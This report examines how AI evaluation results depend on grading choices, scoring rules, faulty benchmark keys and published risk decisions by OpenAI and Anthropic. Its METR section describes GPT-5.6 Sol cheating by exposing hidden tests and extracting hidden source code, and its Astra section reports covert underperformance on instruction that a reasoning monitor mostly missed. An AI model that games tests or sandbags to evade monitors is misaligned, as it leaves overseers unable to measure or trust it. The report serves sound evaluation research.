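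Yagubyan's 13.6% is the share of a grader's verdicts that go against the majority, while Epstein's re-run rates count disagreements between two runs. If 14% of verdicts go against the majority and there are no ties, two randomly chosen runs disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Yagubyan also randomized the order of the answers, so the 13.6% may include order effects, and picked pairs of similar quality, so it probably exceeds the rate for answers of clearly different quality.

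Evaluators can reduce this noise by setting the model's temperature to zero, which cut the rate of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. They can also use the majority verdict from several runs. At the normal temperature, the majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time, although the most contested tasks needed more than 50 runs.

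Stored replies can make a grader look more consistent than it is. When Anand first repeated the grading, the service returned a stored copy of the earlier reply in 99.8% of cases. An evaluator who missed this would have reported an almost perfectly consistent grader. Readers of a consistency claim therefore need to know whether the evaluator turned this storage off.

### Answer order and length

A consistent grader can still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI models from nine providers in about 541,000 judgments, with the temperature at zero and stored replies turned off. Each pair of answers appeared in both orders, and the paper measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Yet Qwen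 scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency between runs, so a report that gave only that score would make it look like one of the best graders.

Anand's 8.6-point advantage for the first answer corresponds to 0.043 on this scale if there are no ties, so the typical bias is similar in the two experiments: the median among the 21 graders is 0.045. But the bias varies so much between graders that an evaluator needs to measure it for the grader in use or show every pair in both orders.

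Norman and colleagues and Anand seem to disagree about answer length. Norman and colleagues compared pairs of answers and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every grader). Anand graded single answers and found that longer answers to the same question tended to earn higher grades, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.25 on the public question sets. Neither correlation can distinguish a preference for length from longer answers being better. On Anand's own questions, many of which set a format or length, the correlation was close to zero, so the choice of questions may matter as much as the grader.

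### Prompts, rating scales and the choice of grader

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) varied several choices at once. Ten AI models rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521, with three levels of prompt detail and four numerical scales. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all the ratings to a scale from 1 to 7 and compared them with the average rating from 10 or 15 people for each sentence.

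| Choice varied | Average shift, sentiment | Average shift, toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.06 points | 0.19 points |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 points | 0.15 points |
| Model | 0.08 points | 0.15 points |

Most of these shifts are small, but changing the scale moved one toxicity grader's average by 0.93 points. Much of the effect comes from a single scale, the one from −3 to 3. Graders rated sentences as more toxic on it, perhaps because they took zero to mean neutral rather than moderately toxic. Without that scale, the average effect of scale choice on toxicity scores falls to 0.07 points. A reader who knew only that an evaluator had converted scores to a common range could not detect this effect.

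In a second test, the same models received 600 difficult questions with the correct answers and judged whether another model's responses matched those answers. They were right 96.5% of the time on average. Accepting a wrong response accounted for 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest.

The drop of 28.9 percentage points concerns only the grader's errors, so its effect on the system's score is much smaller. A grader with 96.5% accuracy makes 21 errors in 600 responses. If it wrongly accepts 17 responses and wrongly rejects 4, the score rises by 13 responses, or about 2 percentage points. If it wrongly accepts 11 and wrongly rejects 10, the score hardly changes. The longer prompt would therefore lower the score by about 2 points, which could reverse the order of two close competitors.

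How much a model reasoned before its verdict affected neither accuracy nor the balance between the two kinds of error. The accuracy figures may be too high, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff determined most of the correct verdicts by near-unanimous agreement among the graders they were testing, so a mistake shared by nearly all the graders would count as correct.

Yagubyan tested two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The wording may not have caused all of these changes, because each majority came from only 20 runs. On a closely contested question, a second set of 20 runs with the same prompt could produce a different majority.

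### Agreement with human graders

The statistic evaluators choose to validate an automated grader can decide whether it passes. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 AI models, as graders, with three human annotators on 1,994 answers. Of these models, 36 met the paper's correlation criterion, but only 27 of those also passed a test based on Cohen's kappa, which required them to agree with the annotators at least about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

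A consistently harsh grader can pass the first test and fail the second. In an example from Han and colleagues, a grader that always scores 0.3 points below the human annotators on a scale from 0 to 1 has a correlation of 0.95 with them but a kappa of only 0.45. Between 18 and 33 models passed the second test, depending on where Han and colleagues set the pass mark.

Norman and colleagues recommend kappa for a similar reason. On MT-Bench, their graders' raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than their kappa. For example, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of this gap. If two raters would agree by chance a third of the time, as Norman and colleagues roughly assume for this benchmark, 85% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.78. Ties may account for the rest. When calculating raw agreement, Norman and colleagues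 leave out pairs that people called a tie, but they don't describe doing the same for kappa. Readers therefore need to know how the evaluator treated ties as well as which statistic they used.

A grader validated on one kind of task may also be unreliable on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of 21 graders on MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, but came 20th on JudgeBench, where they record whether an answer is correct. Reporting a grader's agreement on an existing benchmark therefore does not show that it suits the test at hand.

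### Grading harmful answers and refusals

Of the ratings in these experiments, Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity ratings are the most similar to safety-test grading, and they suggest that such grading is less stable than grading for sentiment. Changing a single choice moved the average toxicity rating by more than 0.2 points in 28% of cases, compared with 3% for sentiment. People also agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure like kappa for more than two raters) of 0.68 compared with 0.86.

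Still, rating how offensive a sentence is differs from recognising a partly useful answer about a pathogen, because an answer's politeness doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also removed the most toxic sentences to protect the people rating them, so the test does not cover the extreme cases. They cite a 2025 paper by Beyer and colleagues as showing that inconsistent choices of evaluator alone can make safety results incomparable across papers.

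Because harmful answers are often rare, even an accurate grader can distort the reported failure rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful, so the true failure rate is 2%, and the grader is wrong about 35 answers, so its accuracy is 96.5%. If all 35 errors are harmless answers marked as harmful, the reported failure rate is 5.5%. If the grader misses all 20 harmful answers and wrongly flags 15 harmless ones, the reported rate is 1.5%. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so safety evaluators need to report both kinds of error.

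### Why the experiments rank the choices differently

Anand concludes that the grading method matters more than the number of graders. Epstein advises evaluators to choose the method before the model, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the model the dominant source of variation. Yagubyan found that the type of task explained about 31% of the variation in consistency, while the choice of grader explained almost none.

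One reason is that Epstein counted individual outcomes, whereas Vaugrante and Hagendorff looked mainly at average ratings and types of error. Epstein's panel shows that many outcomes can change while the total hardly moves, so the same grading choice can have a large effect on one measure and a small effect on the other.

The size of an effect also depends on which alternatives the experimenters included. Yagubyan compared two related models from one developer, which limited how much the choice of model could change the results. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared ten models from seven developers. The choice of rating scale still affected their toxicity ratings more than the choice of model did, but only because they included a scale from −3 to 3. In Anand's experiment, replacing the panel of nine with the six current models raised MT-Bench's ceiling about as much as changing the rubric did.

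Noise further complicates the comparison. On 47 ambiguous answers in the accuracy test, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that two models with the same settings disagreed 36.5% of the time. Changing only the amount of reasoning altered 13.5% of verdicts on these answers, though it had no clear effect on accuracy. Some of the disagreement between models may therefore be ordinary variation between runs. Epstein subtracted this variation, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not.

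Finally, some tasks left more room for judgement than others. A grader given the correct answer has less to decide than one that sets its own standard. Probably no single ranking of grading choices by their effect on results holds for both a mathematics test and an open-ended safety test.

### Which disclosures the results support

The case for disclosing a detail is strongest when changing it altered results in more than one experiment.

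| Disclosure item | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Model used as grader | Changed reliability, bias and the type of error in several experiments | Strong |
| Rubric, rating scale and reference answers | Raised MT-Bench's ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798; one scale inflated toxicity ratings | Strong, though their separate effects are unclear |
| Order of answers in pairwise grading | Gave the first answer an 8.6-point advantage in one experiment; the bias varied widely in another | Strong |
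| Repeated runs | Changed verdicts in the experiments of Yagubyan and Epstein | Strong |
| Agreement statistic and treatment of ties | Changed which graders passed, and how good the same grader looked | Strong |
| Grader's freedom to depart from a rule | Changed consistency in nine games | Moderate; untested on rubrics |
| Graded items behind each conclusion | Related loosely to stability in four findings | Weak |
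| Amount of reasoning by the grader | Had no clear effect in one accuracy test | Little so far |
| Company serving the grader | Had a small effect for one model that Anand reached by two routes | Little so far |

The experiments provide less evidence about how much the grader's exact version affects results, because they compare models with different names, not successive versions under one name. Epstein's re-runs took place six weeks after the first runs, so an unannounced update could have affected them, but he could not separate that effect from ordinary noise.

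Evidence about human graders is also limited. On one older set of news summaries, Anand found that crowd workers disagreed roughly twice as much as experts about which systems were better, relative to the real differences between the systems. This comparison supports disclosing graders' qualifications, but it does not test the effects of training, blinding or how evaluators settle disagreements.

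None of the experiments measured how much a score changes when an evaluator counts refusals, unreadable verdicts or abstentions differently. Epstein let the models on his panel answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

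## Cases in which the scoring rule decided the result

Published evaluations rarely allow comparisons as clean as those in the experiments on graders, but four from 2025 and 2026 come close because someone scored the same models under a second rule or later checked the tests and answer keys. In a virology test and an estimate of how long a task an AI agent can handle, evaluators had to choose between defensible rules. In the software benchmark SWE-bench and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, some of the tests or answer keys were faulty.

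### One correct answer or all of them

Reed and colleagues compared two answer formats for the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. When the models had to pick a single answer, as in OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. When SecureBio later had them identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. o3 therefore appeared no better at virology than o1 in the first format, but clearly better in the second.

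A stricter scoring rule can magnify a small difference in knowledge. Suppose each question has five statements, and a model must judge all five correctly to earn the point. If judgements are independent, a model that is right on 85% of statements earns the point on 44% of questions (0.85⁵). A model that is right on 81% earns it on 35% (0.81⁵), so a four-point gap in statement accuracy becomes a nine-point gap in the score.

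Reed and colleagues mention in a footnote that OpenAI used an early version of the test with a slightly different set of questions, so o3's fall from 59% to 44% can't be attributed to the scoring rule alone. This difference affects the ranking of o3 and o1 less, because both models took the same version in each comparison.

OpenAI's report stated the answer format, so readers can see why the two sets of scores differ. Without that detail, SecureBio's lower score for o3 might have looked like a failed attempt to reproduce OpenAI's result.

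### Whether cheating counts as success

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon. An agent with a 50% time horizon of ten hours would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about ten hours. The time horizon is not how long an agent can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

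METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of supporting software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

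| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Run discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task therefore seems too long for the model to complete at least half the time under the first rule, but not under the other two, which move the estimated horizon towards longer tasks.

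METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The result depends heavily on which runs METR flagged and how it treated them. A horizon of 270 hours is also far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable measurements, since it extrapolates from tasks that take a person a day or less to tasks that would take nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the flagged runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is 11,400 hours.

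Each rule also depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data. Counting cheating as failure may understate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Discarding the cheating runs treats them as otherwise typical, although a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Even the lowest figure could be too high if METR missed some cheating. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the result may come from the instructions.

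The interval of 5 to 40 hours describes the uncertainty under one scoring rule, and it contains neither 71 nor 270. A reader given only "11.3 hours, 95% interval 5 to 40" would not know that another rule gives a figure more than 20 times higher. In the earlier case that OpenAI cites in its playbook for evaluators, a similar decision about GPT-5.4 changed the estimate by a factor of about two.

The choice of scoring rule also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer reports that the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule.

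The best scoring rule depends on the question. Someone who wants to give software work to an agent needs to know how often it completes the task within the rules, so cheating should count as failure. Someone worried about an agent breaking out of its restrictions may see a successful exploit as evidence of a different capability, but would learn more from a count of these exploits than from a time horizon that mixes them with tasks completed within the rules.

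### Software tests that reject correct solutions

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. OpenAI found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Such a test might require a specific function name that the problem description never mentions.

OpenAI audited only problems that models had failed, where overly strict tests would be concentrated, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so at least 16.4% of them (82) are flawed. If no solution could pass any of those 82, a perfect programmer would score no more than 83.6%. An audit of failures would also miss most tests that accept wrong solutions, because those would mostly affect problems that models appear to solve.

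OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This makes the flawed tests more misleading, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the details an overly strict test requires, while a model that produces a different correct solution fails. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

In its other 2026 audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a separate benchmark of software tasks, were broken, or roughly 220. This estimate covers the whole public set, so it is a better measure of the benchmark's overall quality than the 59.4% figure is for SWE-bench Verified. If the broken 30% were impossible to pass, a model that scored 60% would have solved six-sevenths of the sound tasks, although some broken tasks may accept solutions.

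OpenAI has an interest in both audits, because evaluators score its models on these benchmarks and flawed tests make a model's failures easier to excuse. Other people can check its verdicts here because the tasks and tests are public.

### Errors in FrontierMath's answer key

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult, original mathematics problems. Tiers 1 to 3 go up to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. A program compares the model's answer with a stored solution, so no grader has to decide how good an answer is. The score still depends on the people who wrote the question, the solution and the checking program.

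*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported at the benchmark's launch in November 2024 that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the original estimate as 7%. At that time, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and cautiously assumed an error rate of 10%.

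Both estimates were far too low. Epoch AI announced on May 11, 2026, in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that people would check them. It released the corrected version on June 12. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The share was similar in both parts, with 128 of 300 problems corrected or removed in Tiers 1 to 3 and 19 of 50 in Tier 4.

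The changelog gives these counts without describing the errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls them "small but critical". *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a commentary on the correction, lists lost signs, answers that were off by one, and mistakes in turning a solution into checking code. It cites no source, so this account is unconfirmed. In 2025 Epoch AI had named three kinds of fault: ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and faulty checking programs.

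Three earlier corrections, from January 2026, are better documented. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, two of them concerned Tier 4:

- For one problem, the grading program was at fault. The institute regraded the answers it had stored, and five GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 configurations turned out to have solved it.
- For another, the question itself was wrong. Old answers were useless here, so the institute put the corrected question to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Two of them solved it.

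The private set has 48 problems, so each of these corrections raised the score of any model that gained from it by about two percentage points. The third case involved a misstated public problem. Several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but its designers had intended a different one. The institute fixed the wording but did not change the old scores, because it uses the public problems only as illustrations.

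### How the correction changed FrontierMath scores

Epoch AI reported that all models' scores rose in June, while their ranking stayed similar. GPT-5.4 Pro's results illustrate the size of the change. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the original results, and Doroshenko lists the results on the corrected set in a newsletter about benchmark scores.

| Part of the benchmark | Original private set | Corrected private set |
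|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | About 50% of 290 problems | 82% of 285 problems |
| Tier 4 | 38% of 48 problems | 59% of 41 problems |

The 50% is an average of two published figures, 52% for problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and 42% for the others. Removing bad problems explains little of the increase. If GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all the removed problems, removing them alone would have raised its score from 50% to 51% on Tiers 1 to 3, and from 38% to 44% on Tier 4. Most of the remaining increase probably comes from the corrected problems, although variation between runs or a change of settings may have contributed.

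The errors mostly lowered scores, which is unsurprising because Besiroglu and colleagues designed the problems so that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem is marked wrong, and a model that makes a mistake is unlikely to make the same one as the key. Running the test again would not have revealed these errors. They also lowered strong models' scores the most, since a model that couldn't solve a problem lost nothing when the key was wrong.

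Faulty answer keys can distort conclusions about the limits of AI as well as individual scores. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that models had solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at least once, and estimated that this figure would stay below 70% even with unlimited runs of the same models. After allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it judged that 20% were probably out of reach for current models. About 43% of the problems in these tiers later needed correction or removal, so some of that 20% may have been out of reach because the answer key was wrong.

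The institute announced new scores for only a selection of notable models, according to posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. It has kept the original version online, labelled as old. A reader who compares an older model's 2025 score with a newer model's score on the corrected set would mistake some of the correction's effect for progress.

### Failed connections and shortcuts

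The old FrontierMath page also provides some evidence, missing from the experiments on graders, about results that an evaluator could not obtain properly. When a connection to a model kept failing, Epoch AI usually marked the answer as wrong. It reported a score of 2% for Grok 4 on Tier 4, which is one problem in 48, and disclosed that errors had affected eight of the 48. Leaving out those eight would give 2.5%, and if Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% with three answers marked wrong for the same reason, so its score could have been at most 25%. Readers can calculate these limits because Epoch AI published the number of failed connections.

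A shortcut is harder to classify. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI found in a preliminary analysis that it seemed to have skipped much of the intended work by using a 2011 preprint. The problem's author didn't know about the preprint. Unlike the exploits that METR flagged, using it broke no rule, and mathematicians use the literature in the same way. But the point it earned is weaker evidence of original mathematical reasoning than the benchmark's designers intended.

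### Who was able to find the problems

SWE-bench Pro's public tasks allowed OpenAI to audit a benchmark it had not designed. FrontierMath gives outsiders much less to inspect, since only 12 of the original 350 problems are public. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an outside reader still found one of the first examples nonsensical as stated. The mathematician who wrote the problem replied that its statement had contained a nonsensical formula, since fixed, but thought that dismissing the whole problem as nonsense went too far.

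Nobody outside could do the same for the other problems. OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that Epoch AI may not share the questions and answers without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI had all 290 private questions in Tiers 1 to 3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 questions in Tier 4. Only OpenAI, Epoch AI and whoever they chose to consult could therefore notice a wrong answer in the key. Many errors remained for 19 months after the launch.

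Models had seen some of SWE-bench Verified's public tasks in training, so the delay does not show that publishing FrontierMath's problems would have been better. A private benchmark still needs a substitute for outside readers, such as repeated reviews by people who did not write the problems. FrontierMath's first such review covered a random sample and found an error rate of about 5%, so a second reviewer does not guarantee that errors are found.

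METR instead published its results under all three rules, along with its definition of cheating. A reader who disagrees with the standard rule can use another figure or conclude, as METR did, that none is good enough. But a reader who defines cheating differently would need the records of individual runs to calculate a new estimate.

METR's openness also depended on OpenAI's consent. METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR understood informally that the staff would check for confidential information, and it reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI could still have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

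### Why the cases give no rate of error

People learn of a faulty scoring rule when somebody has enough access to find the fault and is willing to publish it, as happened in these four cases. The cases show that a scoring choice can reverse a comparison or change a headline number severalfold, but not how often this happens. If an evaluation had a private test, a single undisclosed scoring rule and no later audit, outsiders would be unable to tell whether its scoring was sound.

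The filter may also favour errors that lower scores. Developers have much more reason to examine problems that their models fail than problems that their models pass. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath both found checks that had held scores down. Checks that accept wrong answers may be just as common in other benchmarks, but because they raise scores, fewer people with access to the tests would gain from finding them.

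## How evaluators explain the step from scores to risk conclusions

Even with a sound answer key and a suitable scoring rule, someone has to decide what a score implies about risk. A developer may have to say whether a model could help an expert build a new kind of weapon, and its answer determines which safeguards it applies and sometimes whether it releases the model. OpenAI and Anthropic published several decisions of this kind in 2026. Outsiders can follow parts of the reasoning closely, but they have to trust people inside the company about other parts.

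### Three ways to reach a conclusion

An evaluator can set one threshold on one test, set several indicative thresholds, or make a holistic judgement. An indicative threshold is a result that counts as evidence for a conclusion without settling it.

| Way of deciding | In the laboratory test | What an outsider needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold on one test | The capability is present at 60% or above | The threshold, when the evaluator set it, the scoring rule, and whether the score or one end of its interval must pass |
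| Several indicative thresholds | The evaluator adds tests of planning and equipment use, each with its own threshold | Every threshold, how many the system must cross, and what evidence could outweigh them |
| Holistic judgement | Specialists look at the scores, read transcripts and decide | Who decided, what they considered, their reasons, any dissent, and a result that would have changed their minds |

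Without these details, readers can't tell whether a different result would have changed the conclusion. Even the fixed threshold is ambiguous if the evaluator doesn't say whether the score itself or the lower end of its interval must reach 60%. The laboratory test's 62% passes only if the score itself counts, because the lower end of its interval is below 60%.

Evaluators don't always follow their own thresholds. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with experimental supporting software. The threshold was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the relevant danger level, mainly because of a survey of 16 employees. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical forum post about the decision, acknowledges that Anthropic was open about being in a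 "gray zone" where its tests were no longer conclusive.

The case for holistic judgement is that tests of dangerous capabilities are immature and often conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two examples of misleading tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it recalled from memory. In a protein-binding test, some earlier versions of the model used a label in the test environment to work out how many correct answers to expect. People who read the transcripts can discount such scores, which a fixed rule would count in full.

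An evaluator can publish conditions in advance and still depart from them. For example, it could write that it expects to conclude that the system has the capability if the system passes two of three tests, unless transcripts show that the system memorized the answers. If it later decided otherwise, it would have to explain why. McCaslin and colleagues ask for conditions of this kind, but none of the three model reports from spring 2025 stated them concretely. OpenAI's biological tests for Astra suggest that an evaluator can partly meet this request even when its tests are immature.

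### OpenAI's biological thresholds for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two main levels. In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI treats Astra as High but not Critical.

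Four tests inform the decision about High.

| Test for High | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is rarely written down) | 80%, from experts' most common answers | 63.33% | 90.00% |
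| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because it trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so the unadjusted score may understate their capabilities. Astra exceeds three of the four thresholds with this rule and only two without it. The difference comes from the tacit-knowledge test, where Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and OpenAI counted as correct another 16 that it had refused or answered only partially for safety reasons. If OpenAI had excluded those 16, the score would have been 38 out of 44, or 86%, which also exceeds the threshold.

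Readers can make this check because OpenAI published both scores and the threshold. But OpenAI doesn't say how many of the four thresholds a model must exceed to count as High, so readers can't tell whether exceeding two would have been enough. OpenAI describes the classification as precautionary. It also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are close to saturation, the point at which strong models all score too high to be distinguished.

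OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction to assess the Critical level. Where it also tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which had less training to refuse requests, the table shows the better of the two results.

| Test for Critical | Indicative threshold | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells will package successfully | Rank correlation of 0.600 | 0.528 |
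| How mutations change a human protein's function | Share of variance explained (R²) of 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | Composite score of 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve | Prediction error of 9.40 or less | 12.58 |

Astra crossed none of the four thresholds and came close only to the first. Readers can see from the thresholds which results would have counted against OpenAI's conclusion, but not how many of them would have reversed it. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to revise them. To set the thresholds for three of the tests, it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It doesn't say whether it set the thresholds before seeing Astra's scores. This matters because an evaluator who already knows a score can set the threshold just above it.

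A score below a threshold is also weak evidence of low capability if the model underperformed on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instruction also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. The experiment does not show that Astra underperformed on purpose in the biological tests, where it had no such instruction.

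### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's decision about Astra's cyber capabilities took less than four weeks. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, citing internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. On August 18, it still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model that OpenAI had placed at this level.

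Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets.

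"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker claim than "meets", because it only requires the evidence to leave the question open. The August 7 post names no test or score, so an outsider could not tell what result would have ruled Critical out. The post gives more detail about the consequences. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

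By September, OpenAI had built a second version of ExploitBench from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, because older flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data. Astra built working attacks far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Readers can debate whether this request counts as human intervention only because the system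 card describes the first build, which the September 1 post does not mention.

The card's text gives no cyber test score that would count as Critical, so the decision was a holistic judgement of whether the evidence fits the definition. The words "many" and "hardened" in the definition leave most of the room for judgement. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

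OpenAI's experts and Irregular may have tested different products or meant different things by "hardened". Readers cannot check, because OpenAI is withholding product names and configurations while the flaws may still be unpatched. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the conclusion depends on the word "hardened", and readers can't tell exactly what it means. OpenAI also doesn't say which of the two conditions Astra met, although its description of the model resembles the first. Neither the August 7 post nor the September 1 post mentions any disagreement among the people who made the assessment.

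### Anthropic's findings for Claude Opus 5.5

A successful attack is direct evidence that a model has a capability, but a conclusion that a model falls short is harder to check because it rests on what the tests did not find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, contains two such negative conclusions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links capabilities to required safeguards, distinguishes CB-1, the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 system card explains that the model performed much like an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model.

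This reasoning comes close to a stated condition, since it could not rule out a model without those weaknesses. But readers need the earlier model's documents to learn what the weaknesses were. Any mistake in the decision about Mythos 5.1 would also carry over through the comparison, so the outside review of that decision, which urged Anthropic to develop new tests, is relevant to Opus 5.5 too.

Anthropic had used similar arguments before. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, concluded that the model did not advance beyond Anthropic's most capable existing model. Anthropic likewise described Claude Opus 5's AI research abilities as comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. Each comparison may be sound, but a series of small improvements could add up to a large one. An outsider would want each new model compared with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor.

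The standard itself has changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies, CB-2 formerly concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped an expert team without being able to replace a leading specialist might meet the old wording and not the new one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. Readers who compare conclusions from different months therefore need to check which version of the threshold applied.

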